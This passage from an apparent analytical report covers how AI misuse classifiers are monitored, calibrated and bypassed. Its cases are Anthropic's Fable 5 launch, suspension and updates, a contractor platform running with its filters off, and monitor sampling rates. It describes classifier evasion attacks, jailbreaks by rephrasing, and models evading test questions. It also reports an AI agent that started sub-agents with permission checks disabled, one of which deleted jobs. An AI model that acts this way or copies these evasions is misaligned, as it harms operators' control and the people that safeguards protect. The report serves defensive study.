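Llama Guard's high scores suggest comparing two classifiers' scores on each request instead of tracking each classifier's scores over time. In a larger test, Leong attacked DeBERTa with 100 prompts, and 49 ended with a score in the safe range. The system flagged a request if DeBERTa's score and a second classifier's score differed by more than they do on 95% of clean inputs. It flagged 37 of the 49 when the second classifier was Llama Guard and 46 when it was Text-Moderation. Random strings of the same length triggered the Llama Guard comparison only 6 times in 49, so it was responding mainly to the attack rather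 than the odd text.

This method can catch a single attack, however rare attacks are. But if 5% of harmless requests exceed the limit, a service with 10 million requests a day gets 500,000 false flags. A general-purpose model, gpt-4o-mini, caught 41 of the 49 attacks and flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. At that rate, the same service would still get 70,000 false flags a day.

The comparison also depends on the attacker not having access to the second classifier. In a separate test on two versions of DeBERTa, an attack that used both models' weights ended with both scores in the safe range for 11 of 20 prompts, though some had started there. The attack succeeded on 6 of the 13 prompts that both models first scored as harmful.

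### Why real traffic breaks the guarantee

Like the threshold guarantee described earlier, the scan martingale's false-alarm limit assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of harmless requests does not matter, but real requests come in conversations. Suppose three scores in a row are more extreme than all 500 stored ones. Each multiplies the stake by about 14, so together they take it past 1,000 and set off the alarm. If harmless requests were independent, the chance of three such scores in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, but a novelist who sends three messages about a murder scene could easily produce them.

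Similar messages within a conversation also affect the sliding comparison. A window of 100 independent scores typically differs from the reference by around 0.1. If the window instead holds five conversations of 20 very similar messages each, it carries about as much information as five independent scores, and chance differences of 0.4 or more become common. A threshold calibrated on shuffled prompts would therefore be far too low.

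Varied harmless prompts cause false alarms even without long conversations. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with 3,768 prompts from five sources, including code and fiction, the sliding comparison's false-alarm rate on DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing was the main cause. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

Leong recommends sampling from separate conversations and updating the reference as harmless traffic changes. But if an attacker increases harmful traffic slowly enough, the updates will add those requests to the reference, and they will stop looking unusual.

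### One attack in 100,000 requests

Most attacks are a tiny share of traffic. In Leong's simulations, the sliding comparison detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of requests were harmful. CUSUM and EWMA, two methods that accumulate small differences over time, reached the same detection rate when 4% of requests were harmful, after about 930 requests. These figures are approximate because each level was tested on only 20 streams. It is also unclear whether CUSUM works on varied traffic, since its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run and stayed near 6% in another.

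In the earlier example, a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, or one in 100,000. A window of 100 requests therefore has about a 0.1% chance of containing an attack. One attack can change *D* by at most 0.01, well below the alarm threshold of 0.29 in one of Leong's DeBERTa tests.

A larger window does not help much. The attacks can change the distribution of all traffic by at most 0.00001. Even with a perfectly known reference and independent requests, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 18 billion requests, or five years of traffic, to detect a difference that small.

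The number of flags is no better a signal. The layer in that example produces 5,000 false flags and 90 correct ones a day. If its detection rate drops from 90% to 40%, it produces 50 fewer flags a day. Chance alone moves the number of false flags by about 70 from day to day, so nobody would notice the drop.

The developer can get a much clearer answer by sending 200 known harmful prompts through the live system each day. The layer normally flags 180 of them, give or take 4. If its detection rate drops to 40%, it flags about 80, and the developer could see the problem after the first 20 prompts. Even a drop to 80% would be noticeable within a day. The test adds 0.002% to the traffic.

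| What changes | Distribution of all scores | 200 known harmful prompts a day |
|---|---|---|
| The layer catches 40% of known attacks instead of 90%, and harmless scores stay the same | No visible change | About 80 flags instead of 180 |
| Every score moves by a large amount | Clear change | Clear if the detection rate also changes |
| Attacks become ten times as common | No visible change | No change |
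| Attackers find a technique the layer misses | No visible change | No change until the developer adds examples |

For the last two rows, the developer needs to look at smaller groups of requests. If all 100 attacks come from one account, they may be most of that account's traffic even though they are invisible in the total. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to find ways of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Each request used a different technique. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger operation. On a service with 10 million daily requests, those 12,000 would be about 0.1% of one day's traffic, but they would stand out if the developer could link them to one sender.

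Attackers make that hard. According to the same report, a hacktivist rotated stolen access keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own, and a reseller's account carried traffic from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

### Test prompts with known answers

Known harmful prompts can also reveal that a check has stopped working. Some safety layers ask a reasoning model to score each request, and limit how many tokens it may use. The model reasons before it answers, so if the limit is too low, it returns nothing. Leong gave three such models 100 prompts each with a limit of 16 tokens, and none returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, they scored 99% to 100% of the prompts. If the surrounding software treats an empty reply as "safe", the low limit lets every attack through without an error message.

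Harmless test prompts might not expose this fault. OpenAI's o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to score half of the simple harmless prompts, but 117 tokens to score half of the harmful prompts with attack strings. With a limit of 80 tokens, it would score nearly all of the harmless prompts, but it scored only 13% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts were also longer, so length may explain the difference. Either way, a developer who tested only with short harmless prompts would conclude that the check worked.

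The developer has to grade the results strictly and make the test prompts hard to recognize. Leong tested a related idea by hiding a factual question in each of 1,950 sessions with three models to see whether an attacker had taken over the model. The questions caused only one false alarm in 400 clean sessions. But simple rules for spotting short factual questions caught 38% to 60% of them, so attackers could behave well whenever they spotted one. The grading was also too lenient, accepting any reply that was neither empty nor a refusal. As a result, in all 150 sessions of one test, GPT-5.1 gave an evasive answer dictated by the attacker without triggering an alarm.

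### Reading stored conversations

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's September report describes someone who used Claude to find goods for Russian government and defence customers, though each price request and tender document looked ordinary. In another case, an app company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles that talked to at least 25,000 people, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

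To find such patterns, a developer usually has to keep conversations for some time. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5 in June 2026 to help find them and to identify false positives. The company said it would not train models on the data, would log all human access, and would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The time limit protects customers but restricts investigations. If someone reports a new jailbreak 40 days after its first use, the evidence from the first ten days is gone.

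Retaining data reduces privacy even for people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that business customers objected to the retention requirement because it made the models hard to use with sensitive information. Anthropic backed away from the requirement in September. Under the new arrangement, customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to keep it, while Anthropic's systems can still monitor it for misuse, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

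OpenAI offers some customers zero data retention, which means it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that the existing safety checks for these customers look at each interaction separately, although some serious risks appear only across several. In August 2026, the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting staff read them. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal.

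Such systems could find known patterns with less loss of privacy. They will probably be less useful for discovering new kinds of attack, since an investigator often has to read the conversations to work out what happened. Strict privacy also helps attackers. Anthropic describes a platform, for virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, that used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests.

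### What misuse reports can show

Anthropic's report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes them as its most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse. OpenAI publishes similar reports. Dataconomy's *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (2025) reports more than 40 disrupted networks. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". According to Anthropic, Google has published a threat tracker on a narrower subject, attempts to copy models' abilities.

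None of these counts gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many cases the companies missed. Fifty published cases could be half of all serious misuse or 1% of it. A rise from one report to the next could mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

A developer could estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Suppose offline review finds 40 cases and outside reports reveal 20, including 10 that offline review also found. Offline review found half of the cases that outsiders reported. If it also found half of all cases, there are about 80 in total, and about 30 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the obvious cases and miss the well-hidden ones.

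Missing cases also make the newest safeguards hard to judge. Apart from one attempt to copy the model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models among its cases. Strong safeguards are one possible explanation, and consistent with this, a bird flu researcher in the report used only Anthropic's weakest models, where the classifiers did not block the work. But Fable 5 was available for less than three months of the period, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

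The reports are better evidence about particular failures, since one case proves that a gap exists. In one surveillance case, a Chinese police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student rephrased the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target. In the virology case, the classifier blocked every exchange about the grant application that started the investigation, but the platform's operator returned within days of losing its accounts and rerouted such requests to other companies' models. A developer can turn the first failure into a test prompt for the next release. Such a test would miss the second failure, because the safety layer had already blocked the requests.

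## What happened in deployed systems, 2025 to 2026

In the first two months after Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic changed the model's safety layer twice and announced no change to the model itself. The US government also forced the model offline for almost three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What changed in the safety layer | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | Wider rules, a larger safety margin, and a fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 | The kinds of safeguard that Anthropic already used |
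| June 12 | Suspension | Nothing: Anthropic withdrew the whole model | The layer itself |
| July 1 | Return | A new cyber classifier aimed at the reported bypass | The fallback and the broad block on biology |
| August 7 | Biology update | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | The block on biology research with possible weapons uses |

### The launch

In April, Anthropic gave its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, because it did not yet have strong enough safeguards for the public. In June it released a successor in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for the selected partners. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The safety layer was therefore the main difference between the public product and the one Anthropic considered too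 dangerous to sell openly.

Anthropic had already listed the layer's basic parts in its May 2025 safeguards report: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it extended the classifiers to more topics and made them more cautious. It also changed the handling of flagged requests so that Opus 4.8 answered those flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one). The system notified users whenever this happened.

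A fallback makes false positives less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. The developer can then tolerate more of them. Anthropic accepted many in biology, partly because of a test on the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

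Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it did not want to delay the release by weeks or months to wait for a more precise classifier, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous. The table shows how it intends to treat each one. The last two columns show an invented example of a classifier at two thresholds. They assume that scores in each category are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 across the four categories.

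| Category | Examples | Intended treatment | Flagged at a threshold of 2.33 | Flagged at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow | 1% | 16% |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction | 20% | 69% |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block | 75% | 98% |
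| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block | 98.5% | 99.98% |

Lowering the threshold from 2.33 to 1 creates a safety margin. The layer now misses about 2% of high-risk requests instead of 25%, but it blocks 16 times as many benign ones.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a disguise lowers the score of every request by 1 point. At the higher threshold, detection of high-risk requests falls from 75% to 37%. At the more cautious layer's lower threshold, it falls from 98% to 84%, so a disguise has to lower the score much further to hide most high-risk requests. Anthropic makes the related argument that a weak jailbreak often works only on requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway.

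A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, may type the same request as a criminal, and no threshold can separate the two. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that reads only the exchange cannot check either, so Anthropic plans to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate users.

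One of the rules also depends on what other companies' models can do. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and Anthropic considers it beneficial to allow searches for flaws those models can find. If a competitor releases a widely available model that can find more flaws, some requests that were blocked should be allowed, even though the wording of the rule stays the same. Anthropic would have to update the classifiers' training examples to keep applying the rule correctly.

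### The suspension and two readings of it

On June 12, three days after launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. According to the company, the government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, which had led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write exploit code.

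The national-security case for acting quickly depends on what officials could have known that day. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 was the same model behind filters. Someone had got past those filters within days, and the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before launch. If the Amazon technique had given access to the model's full abilities, a foreign intelligence service could have used them while Anthropic was still investigating. This account of the concern is a reconstruction, because the published sequence of events comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the danger was small.

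Anthropic argued in its defence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

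This is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report were not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the technique itself is not very dangerous, because users might have produced something worse if they had pushed it further. Anthropic also does not say how many tries the weaker models had or whether they received hints about where to look. Hints matter because a model that can confirm a flaw in a particular file may not be able to find it among thousands.

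In the list it published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which the classifiers are supposed to block. It explains that it blocks automatic generation of exploits because attackers can build on known flaws. The demonstration may have been harmless because weaker models could write the same exploit code, but a request for such code still appears to have passed a layer designed to stop it.

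There is little independent evidence on the dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* relies on Anthropic's post for the test results and adds that users had complained of excessive blocking even before the suspension. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US institute CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is evidence against the whole layer having been weak, and CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but the public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict.

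A security blogger raised a different objection in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an August commentary on the company's document of the same name. The blogger points out that Mythos 5 remained available by invitation only while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, was freely available. The post includes no test to support the comparison. If the models are equally capable, restricting Mythos 5 protects less than it seems to, whichever side was right about the bypass.

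The two readings are compatible, because a bypass can turn out to be minor even if nobody could have been sure of that on the first day. Officials had to decide on June 12, while Anthropic's comparison with weaker models came from a two-week investigation.

### The return on July 1

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognize the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Flagged requests still went to Opus 4.8.

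The figure covers one known technique. An attacker could still repeat it many times or adapt it, as Trajectory Labs had done with an older bypass before launch.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was, so users could not compare it with the launch figure of under 5% of sessions. Because coding was one of the model's main uses, even a small increase would have affected many people. Anthropic accepted more false positives to close a gap that it had itself called minor. The decision makes sense as a condition for getting the model back on sale, even if the security benefit was small.

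Anthropic also did not report whether detection of other attacks changed. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a detector get worse at detecting other attacks when they added examples of one attack family to it, though it worked very differently from Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI's tests of both versions are the most relevant evidence, but Anthropic summarizes them without giving rates.

### The biology update on August 7

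For its biology update, Anthropic changed what it trained the classifier to recognize instead of just moving the threshold. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data, and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology should notice the difference most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

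The 85% reduction counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it does not give the change in the false-positive rate or show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier sent 1,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, and 20 of them were harmful. After an 85% cut, the new one sends 150. Those 150 could include all 20 harmful requests, in which case the update removed only needless blocks, or only 10 of them, in which case it also let 10 harmful requests through each day.

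Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That was the right check, but without detection rates from before and after the update, outsiders cannot tell whether the safety layer became more precise or just more permissive. It probably became some of both, because the company had blocked almost everything in biology at launch, and it would be hard to allow most of a subject without also letting through a few more harmful requests that are cleverly disguised.

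By then, the fallback for flagged requests had also changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 much less capable in biology than Fable 5 and less useful to an attacker. But the safety of a fallback depends on the model that receives the request, so upgrading that model changes the protection even if the classifiers stay the same. The upgrade therefore needs its own test of how much the new model helps with flagged requests.

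Rewriting the rules further will not solve the hardest cases, where a request can look the same whether a drug company or a weapons programme sends it. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Researchers making live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect against. Anthropic has therefore introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives verified professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards, so the protection depends partly on who gets verified.

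### 133 million exchanges without the classifiers

On August 14, a week after the biology update, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers from its models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report revealed that the company's biology classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers.

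About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing the classifiers would have flagged reached a reviewer.

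Protection across a whole service is roughly a product of two numbers:

overall detection = share of attacks that reach the layer × detection rate of the layer

If a safety layer catches 95% of the attacks it sees, but 10% of attacks arrive by a route it does not cover, it catches 85.5% of all attacks. If attackers learn about that route and all switch to it, the layer catches none. Its measured detection rate is still 95%, because testers measure it only on the routes it covers.

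Ordinary testing can miss such a gap completely. Also in May 2025, Anthropic published its detailed argument that its new safeguards were strong enough. The red-teaming and the replay of old jailbreaks behind that argument tested the classifiers themselves, so they could not have revealed that the classifiers were never applied to a large group of users.

The absence of flags could have revealed the problem. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. One later version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, and at that rate the contractors would have triggered about 200 flags a day. The true number would have differed because contractors' conversations are unlike ordinary traffic, but anyone counting flags should have found eleven months without one odd. Sending the known harmful test prompts described in the previous section through the contractor platform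 itself, and checking that the model's replies were blocked, would have worked even better.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read the contractors' messages and flag harmful biological content. Constantin reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams using the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in the remaining 62.

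The result is reassuring about open misuse, but the review could find only what Sonnet 5 detected, and a careful attacker would have disguised the request. The red-teaming transcripts could also contain misuse. Constantin cites a footnote in which Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors during this period, for example as a red-teamer. That attacker's dangerous questions would have looked like assigned work.

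Anthropic also argues that building a biological weapon takes sustained help over weeks, so a few unblocked exchanges would not have been enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions this in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), since someone might be stuck on only one or two steps, and a single good answer could matter a great deal. Anthropic's argument also fits this case poorly, because the contractors had access for months and could have returned as often as they liked.

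The company still rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low, but it revised its earlier assessment for the worse. Mowshowitz and Anthropic worry most about similar gaps that nobody has found. Mowshowitz adds that if he heard someone had beaten the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

Several smaller failures in the same report support that view. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, though Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it. In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them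 deleted many jobs. This activity was not monitored, so Anthropic learned of it only from the damage.

Even where monitoring runs, it may cover very little. Anthropic uses offline monitors to check its internal traffic for misbehaviour by the models themselves. These monitors sampled 25% of the important actions taken through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. At 0.2%, a monitor has about a 2% chance of sampling at least one of ten bad exchanges. The blogger notes that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

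### The November release pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" and had pushed back some launches (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that AI companies should slow down and proposes laws requiring them to.

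News coverage partly confused this release pause with a training delay announced in the same essay. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks applies to training, and that Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Only the release pause concerns the safety layer. It lasts until the classifiers improve, and the passage about it gives no end date.

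Anthropic had faced a similar choice in June, when it released Fable 5 behind crude, very wide filters and refined them afterwards. In November it held the models back instead. The November decision comes closest to holding the remaining risk constant, one of the four kinds of consistency described at the start. Under that approach, the developer delays a more dangerous model if the safety layer has not improved to match. A developer who promised only to keep the same classifier or the same false-positive rate would have had no reason to wait.

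However, the passage gives no detection rate, test or threshold for the standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short, or check whether they meet the standard when releases resume. The announcement might look much the same whether Anthropic ended the pause because the classifiers improved or because it accepted a lower standard.

The commercial cost is also hard to judge. Amodei calls the delays costly, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, at a time of growing criticism from the AI safety community. A one-day rise in the share price is weak evidence about lost revenue, but it suggests that investors did not see the delays as a serious setback. Ortutay reports that Amodei also suggested using the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain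 levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

### Who can check a developer's account

Nearly everything known about the Fable 5 updates comes from Anthropic, which chooses what to measure and which figures to release. The company has been unusually open about some of its failures, and it published the contractor gap with no obvious need to do so. But it gave percentages for two improvements, the blocking of the Amazon technique and the drop in biology fallbacks, and none for the extra coding blocks.

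Outside reviewers can assess only what they have access to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Their review did not cover the biology classifiers.

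A reviewer with that kind of access could not have found the contractor gap while it was open, because Anthropic did not know about it and so could not have written it down. Finding it would have required sending test requests through the company's internal platforms. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". That access would let them look for routes the safeguards don't cover, but only if they think to check those routes.

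### How other developers carry safeguards forward

OpenAI fits new activation classifiers to each model and often launches with stricter policies that it adjusts later, which resembles Anthropic's handling of Fable 5. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are a warning for both companies, because they showed that the model's own refusals had weakened while the outer classifiers hid the change.

Google DeepMind has published more about how its classifiers work than about what happens to them when it releases a new model. Kramár and colleagues had trouble with long inputs, which is evidence that a probe can need replacing when the traffic changes, even if the model does not. They do not show how Google resets thresholds when one Gemini model replaces another, or how much detection changes.

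The companies' safeguards cannot be ranked because the companies publish different information. Anthropic's record contains more known failures partly because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that had never looked for a route its safeguards didn't cover, or had found one and not disclosed it, would appear to have a cleaner history. The Fable 5 case also cannot be used to estimate how often a new model's safety layer needs an urgent repair, since it is one launch by one company under unusual government pressure.

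Developers that publish their models' weights cannot make the people who run those models use a separate guard model. Meta releases guard models such as Llama Guard and Prompt-Guard separately from its language models, so anyone who runs a Llama model decides whether to use a guard, where to set its threshold, and whether to replace it when a new model comes out. An operator can keep the same guard for years, which a company with a hosted model may find hard to do with a probe.

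When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards they contain are the refusals trained into the model, and people who have the weights can train those refusals away. When the Amazon report reached the government, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every user at once and restore it with a new classifier. A developer that had published the weights could have released a better guard, but the people most likely to misuse the model would have had no reason to install it.
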